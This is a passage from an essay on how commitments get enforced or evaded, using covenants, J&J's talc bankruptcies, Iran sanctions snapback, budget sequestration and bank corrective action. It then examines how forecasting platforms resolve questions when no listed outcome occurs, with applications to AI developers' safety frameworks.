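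Parties also renegotiate when nothing has gone wrong. In *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) studied 1,000 credit agreements and found that the parties renegotiated over 90 percent of the long-term ones before maturity, rarely because of distress or default. As Hart and Moore's work on incomplete contracts would suggest, the original contract mostly set the starting point for the next round of bargaining.

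The same breach can also lead to different outcomes depending on the lender's financial health. In *The Loan Covenant Channel*, Chodorow-Reich and Falato (2022) used confidential data from bank supervisors and found that borrowers breached a covenant on more than a third of loans during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. Banks in worse health were more likely to respond by cutting the borrower's credit.

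These bargains can hurt people outside the contract. In *Do Creditor Rights Increase Employment Risk?*, Falato and Liang (2016) found that firms cut jobs sharply after breaching loan agreements, with larger cuts where employees had less bargaining power. The workers had no say in amending the agreements.

Covenants work fairly well for lenders because a lender that waives a serious breach for too little in return may lose its own money. The same arrangement could work for AI safeguards if the party owed them would suffer from an accident, as an insurer might. It would work badly if that party mainly wanted something else from the developer, as OpenAI and Microsoft wanted things from each other in April 2026.

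### Johnson & Johnson's talc subsidiary

A borrower can negotiate with one bank or a group of banks. A company that owes compensation to tens of thousands of injured people can't easily get them all to agree, so it may instead try to change who owes the money.

By October 2021 about 38,000 people were suing Johnson & Johnson, claiming its talc-based baby powder had given them ovarian cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos. The company said its talc was safe, but it could not easily predict its losses. Some claimants won nothing, while in 2018 a Missouri jury awarded 22 women $4.69 billion, which an appeals court later cut to about $2.1 billion.

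Johnson & Johnson used a Texas law that lets a company split in two and divide its assets and debts between the halves. One new company got the consumer business, and the other, LTL Management, got the talc liabilities and filed for bankruptcy two days later. Lawyers call this the Texas two-step. Bankruptcy stops lawsuits against the company that files, and the court extended that protection to Johnson & Johnson, which had not filed.

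Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company had promised to cover LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer business, at least $61.5 billion. In February 2022 Judge Michael Kaplan allowed the bankruptcy to proceed, reasoning that one settlement could compensate people faster and more evenly than decades of jury trials. This is the best argument for the manoeuvre, especially for people who were not yet ill and might otherwise find little money left when they sued.

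The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed his decision in January 2023. It held that a company must be in financial distress to file for bankruptcy in good faith, and LTL could call on $61.5 billion. The judges acknowledged the irony that Johnson & Johnson's generous guarantee had defeated its plan. A much smaller guarantee would have created a different problem, because fraudulent transfer law lets creditors challenge a company that moves assets out of their reach.

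LTL filed for bankruptcy again about two hours after the court dismissed its first case. This time it had weaker backing from Johnson & Johnson and a proposed settlement of $8.9 billion. Judge Kaplan dismissed the second case in July 2023 because LTL's financial distress still wasn't immediate enough.

For its third attempt, Johnson & Johnson asked claimants to vote on a settlement before filing for bankruptcy. The settlement was worth about $8 billion in present value, and the company reported that 83 percent had voted for it, more than the 75 percent the law requires in asbestos cases. Another new subsidiary, Red River Talc, then filed for bankruptcy in Texas in September 2024. Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the plan on 31 March 2025. He found serious defects in the vote, including ballots that lawyers had cast without proper authority from their clients. He also objected that the plan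 would have released claims against companies that were not bankrupt, without the consent of everyone who held such claims. Johnson & Johnson said it would not appeal and would fight the claims in the ordinary courts.

Johnson & Johnson gained time through its three bankruptcies, though none of them freed it from its liabilities. Most claimants could not get a trial for nearly two years after the first filing, and some died while they waited.

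An AI developer could try something similar much more easily. It might transfer a model to an affiliate that never adopted its safety framework, or license the model to a partner with a weaker one. The talc claimants could ask a court to look behind the new company because they had legal claims against the old one. People relying on a voluntary safety framework usually have no such claim, so their protection would depend on whether the framework covered the developer's affiliates and anyone who later acquired the model.

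## Responses that take effect automatically

In many of the cases so far, an actor could avoid the promised response by doing nothing. In 2003, EU finance ministers couldn't reach a majority for the next step against France and Germany, and American officials later declined to decide whether Egypt had experienced a coup. Drafters can prevent this by making the response automatic unless someone acts in time to stop it, as the EU later did with its reverse voting on fines. In theory, unlisted options should disappear if inaction no longer prevents the response.

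The reversal matters most when the body in charge is split. Suppose a committee of 15 needs nine votes to do anything, and seven members want to respond to a breach, five don't, and three are undecided. Seven votes aren't enough to start a response under an ordinary rule. Under a reversed rule, the response goes ahead unless nine members vote to stop, delay or soften it, and only five oppose it.

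But the reversal covers only the step from trigger to response. Someone must still establish that the trigger has fired, and someone must carry out the response. The people who wrote the rule may also be able to repeal it.

### Snapback and the reversed veto

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The deal required the UN Security Council to lift its own sanctions. The governments most worried about Iranian cheating could not be sure the Council would reimpose them, because any of its five permanent members can veto a new resolution (Galbraith 2015, *Ending Security Council Resolutions*).

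The negotiators' solution was a procedure called snapback, which the Council adopted in Resolution 2231. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) reproduces the text. The procedure starts when a state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution, the old sanctions apply again at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

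A veto therefore ends the relief instead of protecting it. The relief also ends if the resolution gets fewer than nine votes from the Council's 15 members.

Galbraith breaks such a clause into who can activate it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes to work. Resolution 2231 made snapback easy to activate, since any one of seven states could do so based on its own belief. She thought this gave adequate protection against arbitrary use, "though with little room to spare".

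Even so, nobody used it successfully for years. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, the year after President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). In January 2020 France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the deal's dispute procedure, whose first stage should take 15 days. They then had the time limit extended indefinitely to leave room for talks. Once a state gives notice, the procedure is automatic unless, as Galbraith notes, that state withdraws the notice within the 30 days. But the E3 could wait as long as they liked before giving notice.

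The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States argued that it still had the right to do so after leaving the deal, because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. The other governments in the deal and the Council's president disagreed. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wrote that the uncertainty prevented him from proceeding. The Trump administration announced that the sanctions were back, but almost everyone else ignored this. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

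### The notice of August 2025

Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, after which the sanctions relief would be permanent. In a letter of 8 August, the E3 (2025) said they were prepared to trigger it unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution by the end of August or accepted a temporary extension of the deal and the resolution. They offered the extension on condition that Iran restore inspectors' access, account for its highly enriched uranium and resume talks with the United States.

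Iran did not accept the offer, and on 28 August the E3 gave notice. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025) lists their grounds, which included Iran's stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft resolution on 8 September but did not schedule a vote while talks continued. Two days later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) announced an agreement with Iran on resuming inspections. The agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have verified its implementation before the 30 days ran out.

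The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the Council's vote on 19 September. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continued relief, while nine members opposed it and two abstained. If the same members had voted on restoring the sanctions under the ordinary procedure, the sanctions would have stayed lifted.

| Question before the Council | For | Against | Result |
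|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the relief (the actual vote) | 4 | 9 | Sanctions return |
| Restore the sanctions (the same views under ordinary rules) | 9 | 4, including vetoes by China and Russia | Relief continues |

China and Russia then proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, to April 2026. The Council rejected the proposal by the same margin on 26 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Under ordinary rules, the two countries could have kept the sanctions relief in place by blocking its removal, but here they needed nine votes to extend it and got four. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

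### A result that Iran, Russia and China reject

China, Iran and Russia had already called the notice "null and void". They argued that the E3 had forfeited the right to give it by siding with the United States after 2018 and keeping some national sanctions on Iran. They also argued that the E3 had not exhausted the dispute procedure. On 18 October the three governments declared that Resolution 2231 had expired in full. Iran's Foreign Ministry added in a letter that the two September votes showed the Council had no consensus that the notice was valid.

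The point about consensus is weak, because the negotiators designed snapback to work without consensus. The objection to the E3's standing is more serious, since the American attempt had failed on that ground in 2020. But the United States, unlike the E3, had announced that it was leaving the deal. If a participant's own lapses cancelled its right to give notice, almost any notice would be open to challenge. The complaint about the dispute procedure, which the E3 had started in 2020 and left open, has some merit. However, the paragraph of Resolution 2231 that governs the notice doesn't require a state to finish the procedure.

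In 2025, the UN Secretariat sided with the E3 and reinstated the sanctions list. The Council had adopted no resolution to continue the relief in either 2020 or 2025. The outcomes differed because officials and most governments accepted the 2025 notice but not the 2020 one, so even an automatic response depended on someone judging that its trigger was valid.

The sanctions then needed people to monitor them. The old resolutions provide for a sanctions committee, which works by consensus, and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Russia and China say neither still exists. In April 2026 they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the proposed experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute also stopped the Council from agreeing on who would chair its committees in 2026, including those unrelated to Iran.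 By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*.

The panel also had a fixed term, and renewing it took an ordinary resolution. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed the renewal, although 11 Council members voted for it. Guterres had proposed members for the panel, but the Council had never approved them, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Under snapback, no country could veto the return of the sanctions, but permanent members could still veto the panel meant to monitor them. The committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, so it still exists on paper.

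By October 2026 the UN Secretariat and most Security Council members considered the UN sanctions on Iran to be in force, but Iran, Russia and China did not. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise missile development. Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor them. Several governments set up a similar team after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

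Snapback worked as a legal mechanism, but Iran has not returned to its nuclear commitments. Inspectors have not been able to verify its stockpile of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. Before the strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the agency referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February makes it hard to say what the sanctions would have achieved alone.

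### The budget cuts meant to be unacceptable

In August 2011, the US Congress passed a law with an automatic response to its own inaction. The Budget Control Act capped discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year, through 2021. It also set up a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to find another $1.5 trillion of savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion by January 2012, automatic cuts would start on 2 January 2013 and make up the difference.

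The drafters meant these cuts to be too unpleasant to allow. Half would fall on defence, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and half on other programmes, which mattered more to Democrats. Congress assumed that 18 percent of the $1.2 trillion would come from lower interest payments, leaving $984 billion to cut over nine years, or about $109 billion a year, with about $55 billion from each half. It exempted Social Security and Medicaid, and capped the cut in Medicare, the health programme for older people, at 2 percent.

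The threat failed to produce a deal. The committee gave up in November 2011, because each party disliked the other's terms on taxes and benefits more than it feared the cuts. On 1 January 2013, the day before the cuts were due, Congress postponed them by two months and replaced $24 billion of that year's total with other savings and revenue, leaving $85 billion. The parties reached no further agreement, and Obama ordered the cuts on 1 March. Most defence programmes lost 7.8 percent of their annual funding and most domestic ones lost 5 percent.

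So the automatic response took effect, and neither party could stop it alone. Discretionary spending fell from about $1.35 trillion in 2011 to $1.2 trillion in 2013, although part of the fall came from the end of the stimulus programme and lower war spending.

Congress soon began to make exceptions. When the aviation agency put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave in April 2013 and flights ran late, Congress took less than a week to let the agency move up to $253 million to end the delays. About 57,000 children lost places in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, but Congress made no similar exception for them that year.

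It then raised the caps for every remaining year.

| Law | Fiscal years | Increase in the caps |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | 2014 and 2015 | $63 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | 2016 and 2017 | $80 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | 2018 and 2019 | $296 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | 2020 and 2021 | About $320 billion |

The increases total roughly $760 billion. The automatic cuts had lowered the caps by about $90 billion a year, so the last two laws more than offset them. Cutting programs that each party valued was supposed to make the cuts intolerable to both, but it also gave both a reason to undo them, since each could get more money for its own priorities.

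The spending caps also excluded money labelled as war funding. In 2019 the Trump administration asked to label $98 billion of ordinary defence costs this way, but Congress raised the caps instead.

The cuts to Medicare lasted longer. Congress suspended them during the pandemic, but it has repeatedly extended them, and they now run into the 2030s. In 2013 it used the first extension to help pay for raising the caps. The cuts may have lasted because a 2 percent reduction in payments to hospitals and doctors is much less visible than a delayed flight.

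### Prompt corrective action for banks

In the 1980s American bank regulators had wide discretion over how to deal with weak institutions, and they often waited. Hundreds of savings and loan associations, which specialised in home mortgages, stayed open after becoming insolvent. Many made risky property loans, since their owners had little left to lose. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. Regulators could easily defend each delay at the time, because closing a lender caused an immediate outcry and the lender might still have recovered if left open.

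Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to sort banks into five categories by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and to act more severely as capital falls. The original thresholds included the following two measures, and a bank that missed either one dropped to the lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of total assets | What follows |
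|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10 percent or more | 5 percent or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8 percent or more | 4 percent or more | Limits on deposits gathered through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8 percent | Below 4 percent | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6 percent | Below 3 percent | Stronger measures, such as a forced share sale, a merger or new managers |
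| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2 percent or less | Government takeover, normally within 90 days |

Regulators can still choose among the stronger measures, and can leave a critically weak bank open for longer if they document why that would work better.

In *Bank Regulation* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how prompt corrective action performed in the financial crisis. More than 300 banks had failed since 2007, costing the fund that insures deposits almost $60 billion. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action because of low capital and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were comparable to those from failed banks that had never been through the process.

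This is a poor result for a system meant to minimize such losses. But the comparison leaves out banks that recovered, and nobody knows how long regulators would otherwise have waited, so it doesn't prove that the old discretion would have done as well. Regulators and others told the GAO that the system had encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

The main weakness was that the trigger relied on reported capital. Suppose a bank's accounts show loans worth 100 and debts of 92, so its capital is 8. If borrowers will repay only 90, the bank is insolvent by 2, but its reported capital stays at 8 until it writes the loans down. Its managers have considerable influence over when that happens. The GAO found that regulators had often spotted trouble before capital fell but had not always acted promptly, and it recommended that they consider adding an earlier trigger.

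Regulators could also interfere with the measurement. In May 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision let IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, count $18 million it received that month as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top category on paper. IndyMac failed in July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion, and the Treasury's inspector general revealed the backdating in December.

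The problem persisted after the crisis, as Silicon Valley Bank showed in March 2023. The bank was well capitalised by the official measures when depositors fled, but accounting rules had let it leave about $15 billion of bond losses out of its capital. Those losses were nearly as large as its entire equity.

### Where the unlisted options go

Automatic responses cannot be avoided through inaction. Russia and China could not preserve Iran's sanctions relief by blocking a vote, and Congress could not escape the budget cuts by failing to agree. A bank regulator could no longer lawfully leave a bank with 1 percent capital alone. Delays and substitutes remained possible, but they usually required a majority or a written justification. Congress postponed the budget cuts for two months in an open vote and stated the amount of replacement savings, so its decision is far easier to judge than the Council's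 conclusions of 2003.

People who want to avoid the response then put pressure on the trigger. IndyMac and its regulator adjusted the figures, and the E3 put off their notice for more than five years. Making the response automatic probably increases this pressure, because people who dislike it know they will have little chance to soften it later. Karnofsky described similar pressure on capability findings at Anthropic, so clauses proposed for AI developers would need a trigger that the developer can't easily adjust.

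Even an automatic commitment is fragile if the people who would bear the response can repeal it by agreeing among themselves. Congress could raise its own spending caps whenever both parties wanted more money, and it did so four times. The sanctions on Iran are harder to repeal, because the Security Council can lift them only with nine votes and no veto, which won't happen as long as its permanent members disagree.

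Refusing to recognise the result works only if the response depends on the cooperation of those who refuse. The owners of a failed American bank can call a takeover illegal, but the government still controls the bank. A federal agency that disputes a loss of funding still can't spend money it doesn't have. UN sanctions, by contrast, are carried out largely by other countries' ports, banks and arms makers, and no court can compel Russia or China to enforce them.

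An automatic response also proceeds whether a delay is useful or evasive. The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement 13 days into the 30-day countdown. It may have been a real opening or an attempt to stall, but the countdown continued. It would have stopped only if the E3 had withdrawn their notice or the Council had voted to continue sanctions relief.

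## How conditional forecasts resolve when no listed outcome occurs

The UN Secretariat and most Security Council members think that sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, but Iran, Russia and China disagree. Anyone forecasting their return would have needed to know whose view would decide the question. A conditional forecast requires two rulings, one on whether the condition occurred and one on which outcome followed. An unlisted option can make either ruling difficult, and the forecaster's score may then depend as much on the resolver (the person or body that makes the ruling) as on the forecast.

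### When the condition never occurs

Metaculus, a forecasting website, builds conditional questions from two existing yes-or-no questions. The parent question states the condition, and the child asks about the outcome. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, forecasters put the chance of a fall in Alphabet's market value at 56 percent if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached a 5 percent market share, and at 44 percent if it did not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores the 44 percent forecast and annuls the other, cancelling it without a score.

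Annulment is reasonable here, because nobody can observe what would have happened to Alphabet if Bing had done better. But it has the awkward effect of leaving some forecasts about commitments unscored. Suppose a question in 2013 had asked whether the United States would suspend aid to Egypt if the State Department found that a coup had taken place. The department decided not to make a finding, so the question would have been annulled, whether a forecaster gave 95 percent or 5 percent. If the condition had been that the army removed the president, the question would have resolved No because aid continued.

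When a forecast depends on an official finding that the trigger has fired, the actor can keep the forecast from being scored by never making that finding. This also distorts forecasters' track records, because an actor that admits the trigger has fired is probably more willing than most to respond as promised. Question writers can reduce the problem by making the condition an observable event, although the resolver then has to make the judgment that the officials avoided.

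### Choices open to the resolver

Suppose the condition occurs and the question lists "halt" and "continue" as answers, but the developer pauses its largest training run and keeps some smaller ones going. The resolver can pick the nearest listed answer, apply the wording strictly, choose a catch-all answer such as "other" if the question has one, or annul the question.

Picking the nearest answer gives every forecaster a score, but people can disagree about which answer is nearest. The pause looks like a halt if most of the developer's computers stood idle, but more like continuing if they were running again within three weeks. Forecasters therefore have to predict the resolver's choice as well as the developer's. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster might give a full halt a 10 percent chance, a partial pause 40 percent and no change 50 percent. If the resolver is equally likely to call a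 partial pause "halt" or "continue", the right forecast for "halt" is 30 percent, three times the chance of a full halt.

Strict wording makes a question's resolution easier to predict. If the question defines a halt as stopping all training, a partial pause does not count. A yes-or-no question then resolves No, but for a question with several named answers, the resolver may find that none fits.

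A residual outcome, "anything else", covers the options nobody listed, but the resolver still has to decide whether an action counts as "halt" or "anything else". A developer that stops 95 percent of its work would be a borderline case.

Annulment protects forecasters from losing points over a badly written question, but it also changes what the forecast means. If the resolver annuls the question whenever the developer does something unlisted, forecasts are scored only when the developer takes a listed option. A forecaster who puts the chances at 42 percent for a halt, 28 percent for continuing and 30 percent for anything else should report 60 percent for a halt, because the two listed options total 70 percent and 42 is 60 percent of 70. A government official who reads that figure as the overall chance of a halt will overestimate that chance by 18 percentage points.

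### The rules at Metaculus and Polymarket

Since April 2023, Metaculus has had separate labels for two kinds of questions that can't be resolved normally. A question resolves as Ambiguous when the facts are too uncertain, for example because news reports conflict. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, or when events have overturned one of its assumptions. An unlisted option is usually a reason to annul, since everyone may know what the actor did. Metaculus doesn't score forecasts on either kind of question.

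Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve questions, and they compare the resolution criteria to a legal contract. They follow the written text whenever they reasonably can, because two careful readers should not get different scores for reading it differently. They may clarify a question while it is open, preferably early and without substantially changing its meaning, and they may correct a mistaken resolution. For questions that might be among the site's most important 1 percent, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to decide the resolution. In its competitions, Metaculus makes the final decision at its "sole discretion".

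In a Metaculus conditional pair, the parent and the child must both be yes-or-no questions, so the child's "No" has to include any unlisted outcome. A writer who wants separate answers for "halt", "continue" and "anything else" needs a multiple-choice question. *Metaculus Introduces Multiple Choice Questions* explains that exactly one answer to such a question occurs and that the probabilities add up to 100 percent. The writer would also have to state in the text that Metaculus should annul the question if the condition never occurs.

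Polymarket is a betting site where traders buy shares that pay $1 if an outcome occurs and nothing if it doesn't. Under its current rules, anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. A first dispute leads to a new proposal. After a second dispute, there are one or two days of debate, and then holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, vote on the result. Disputed cases take four to six days.

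Each Polymarket market has its own written rules, which take precedence over its title. If something unforeseen happens after trading has begun, Polymarket may publish "Additional context", but it cannot use this to change the question's fundamental intent. UMA holders are not strictly bound by these clarifications when they vote. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications*, they have voted against them in the past but now usually follow them.

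Polymarket's clarifications give it a lot of influence over results that it formally leaves to a vote. UMA holders vote in secret and pay a penalty if they vote with the minority, so each has a reason to vote for whatever the others are likely to choose. That should be the correct answer when the rules are clear, but when they are unclear, a clarification from Polymarket gives voters an obvious answer to agree on, even if it isn't the best reading.

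### How a ruling can reverse the scores

OpenAI paused some of the work on Astra, a dangerous model, and soon released it. This case shows how much the ruling on a question's resolution can matter. Suppose a question written in early 2026 had asked whether a developer that reports a model with Critical capability will halt development or continue. Forecaster A assigns probabilities of 0.57 to "halt", 0.38 to "continue" and 0.05 to "other". Forecaster B assigns them 0.42, 0.28 and 0.30.

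A common way to score forecasts is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. All of Metaculus's scores are based on it. A forecaster who gave that outcome 100 percent scores zero and everyone else scores below zero, so higher scores are better. Metaculus's *Scores FAQ* explains that the log score is "proper", which means that forecasters score best on average by reporting what they really believe.

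| Ruling | Score of A | Score of B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | ln 0.57 = −0.56 | ln 0.42 = −0.87 | A |
| Continue | ln 0.38 = −0.97 | ln 0.28 = −1.27 | A |
| Other | ln 0.05 = −3.00 | ln 0.30 = −1.20 | B |
| Annulled | None | None | Neither |

If the developer pauses only partially, forecaster A wins if the resolver calls the pause a halt, and forecaster B wins if the resolver calls it "other". Both think a halt is one and a half times as likely as continuing, so they disagree only about how likely the developer is to do something else. Calling the pause a halt doesn't test that disagreement.

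A leads by 0.31 if the ruling is "halt" or "continue", while B leads by 1.79 if it is "other". A therefore does better on average only if the chance of an "other" ruling is below 0.31 / (0.31 + 1.79), or about 15 percent. A resolver who always picks the nearest listed answer would make A look like the better forecaster year after year and teach B to stop allowing for surprises.

In OpenAI's case, the ruling would depend on when the condition occurred. If "reports" includes the August notice that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability, the best answer is "other". If only the formal finding of 1 September counts, the best answer is "continue" and A wins, because OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run by then.

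### The bet on a TikTok ban

Traders have lost large sums in similar disputes. In one case, Polymarket users bet on whether the United States would ban TikTok before May 2025. They had wagered almost $120 million by 21 January, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors rebel over prediction market’s call on TikTok closure in US*, and the total eventually reached $167 million.

Struct's *TikTok banned in the US before May 2025* reproduces the rules, which called for a "Yes" if the app was "banned for download and/or use by the majority of Americans". A federal law, policy or court had to mandate the ban, and the ban had to have "gone into effect". A sale that satisfied the law would have meant "No". The rules did not mention a president who leaves the law in place and promises not to enforce it.

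TikTok shut itself down on the evening of Saturday 18 January, a few hours before the law took effect. It came back on Sunday, after Donald Trump said that companies keeping it online would face no liability. UMA holders ruled "Yes". Some argued in an online chat that the law had banned TikTok even if nobody enforced it, just as jaywalking is still illegal where the police ignore it.

The objectors argued that an unenforced ban has not gone into effect. Denis Stefanov, who started a petition against the ruling, pointed out that TikTok had closed pre-emptively, so the government had done nothing. The petition, *Demand Accountability for Suspected Manipulation on Polymarket TikTok Ban Vote*, also alleged that large token holders had swayed the vote. A UMA representative replied that many of the large voters are staff who are not allowed to bet, and DL News reported no evidence of rigging. The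 petition had 77 signatures by the end of the week, in a market with about 13,000 traders.

"Yes" was probably the right ruling, but the comparison with jaywalking was a weak argument for it. The Saturday shutdown proves little, for the reason Stefanov gave. But Apple and Google had also removed TikTok from their app stores, and it was still missing several days after the law took effect, so most Americans could not download it. Under the rules, a ban on downloads was enough for a "Yes". The objectors were right that most people would not call this a ban, since anyone who already had the app could keep using it.

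Polymarket's next TikTok market shows that drafters learn from such disputes. Under its rules, given in Struct's *TikTok banned again before May*, the market would resolve "Yes" if a ban became "legally enforceable for any amount of time" between 22 January and 30 April. This included the case where Trump's order delaying enforcement expired or lapsed without a sale, even if the government took no action. The new rules therefore covered the option that the earlier ones had missed, and they relied on a date that anyone could check. But a trader could still argue that a president's order cannot suspend a law, and that the ban had been legally enforceable all along.

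### The bet on an invasion of Venezuela

A year later, Polymarket faced a similar dispute over military action. The market's rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, required an American military offensive meant to "establish control over any portion of Venezuela". In early January 2026, American special forces raided President Nicolás Maduro's compound in Caracas and took him away. The raid killed 75 people. Trump then said the United States would "run" the country.

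Quartz reported that traders had bet more than $10.5 million on an invasion in 2026, most of it on a deadline of 31 January. Polymarket then published a clarification calling the raid a "snatch-and-extract mission" and ruled that Trump's remark, which also referred to continuing talks with Venezuela's government, was not enough to make it an invasion. The implied chance of an invasion dropped below 5 percent. Accrue later listed the bets with January and March deadlines as resolved, with "Yes" worth nothing.

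One trader wrote that "words are redefined at will", and called it absurd that an incursion, the kidnapping of a head of state and the takeover of a country did not count as an invasion. He had a good case in everyday language, but Polymarket's reading fits the rules better. They required an intention to control territory, and the soldiers left with Maduro instead of holding any. Trump's remark was some evidence of an intention to control the country, though a government can also control a country by pressuring the people already in charge.

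The process was less satisfactory than the result. Polymarket interpreted its own rules after the event, when millions of dollars depended on the interpretation, and it had to judge intent, which nobody can observe directly. Another bet avoided this difficulty because, under the rules in Accrue's *US forces in Venezuela by...?*, it depended only on whether American military personnel physically entered the country, and special forces expressly counted. Polymarket resolved a related bet on American forces in Venezuela as "Yes", according to *Polymarket withholds payout on Venezuela invasion bet after US operation*. Traders who had been thinking about invasion or peace had not listed a raid as an option, but a raid clearly met the condition that troops enter the country.

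Partial launches by companies cause the same problem. In November 2025 Polymarket opened its own American exchange to a small group of testers. Traders had bet more than $59 million on whether it would launch that year, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes how they disagreed about whether a soft launch counted. A bet on whether an AI developer will "release" a model would raise the same question if the developer gave it to a few dozen selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

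Two resolvers can also rule differently on the same conduct. At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics during another singer's show, without a microphone. Traders had staked more than $47.3 million on who would perform at the exchange Kalshi, and over $10 million on a similar bet at its rival Polymarket, according to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*. Fortune reported that Kalshi treated her appearance as ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out. The same forecast could therefore have counted as correct on Polymarket and gone unscored on Kalshi.

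### Why people give the residual too little

If a question does offer "anything else", forecasters have to estimate its probability. Experiments suggest that they usually underestimate it. In the best known experiment, reported in *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Other groups saw a version with three of the named branches removed. Participants estimated what share of failures each branch caused.

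People who saw the full diagram gave "all other problems" 7.8 percent. When the researchers removed the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, that figure should have risen to 46.8 percent, because "all other problems" now included the causes on those branches. It rose only to 14.0 percent. When they instead removed the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults, it should have risen to 61.1 percent but reached only 22.7 percent. Participants therefore assigned about 16 percent of the removed branches' probability to "all other problems" in the first case and 28 percent in the second, and spread the rest over the branches they could still see. Professional mechanics showed the same tendency. A branch also seemed more important when the researchers split it into two.

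Tversky and Koehler (1994) argued in *Support Theory* that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A description's support, s, is how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). When someone splits a description into parts, the parts together usually have more support than the whole did, because each part brings examples to mind.

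Under the theory, forecaster A's forecast can become forecaster B's without any new evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "halt" has a support of 6, "continue" 4 and "anything else" 0.5. Dividing each by the total of 10.5 gives 57, 38 and 5 percent, which is A's forecast. Then someone spells out what "anything else" might include. A partial pause gets a support of 2, a restricted release 1.3 and a rewritten policy 1. The total is now 14.3, so the forecast becomes 42 percent for "halt", 28 for "continue" and 30 for the other three options combined, which is B's forecast.

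Spelling out the residual does not always improve a forecast, because it raises the estimate whether that estimate was too low or too high. Tversky and Koehler also asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a given cause. The students gave natural causes 58 percent. When heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were listed separately, the three estimates added up to 73 percent, which was closer to the truth. But splitting unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and the rest raised their total from 32 to 53 percent, although they account for fewer than one in ten American deaths.

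Hirt and Castellan (1988) also questioned how much of the fault-tree result is a mistake, since a participant who no longer sees a branch for the starting system might reasonably put a faulty starter under "battery". If they are right, 46.8 percent is too high a standard. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees?*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against two others. People might fail to think of the missing causes, or they might assume that whoever drew the diagram had included everything important. The paper found that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguous categories sometimes made the problem worse.

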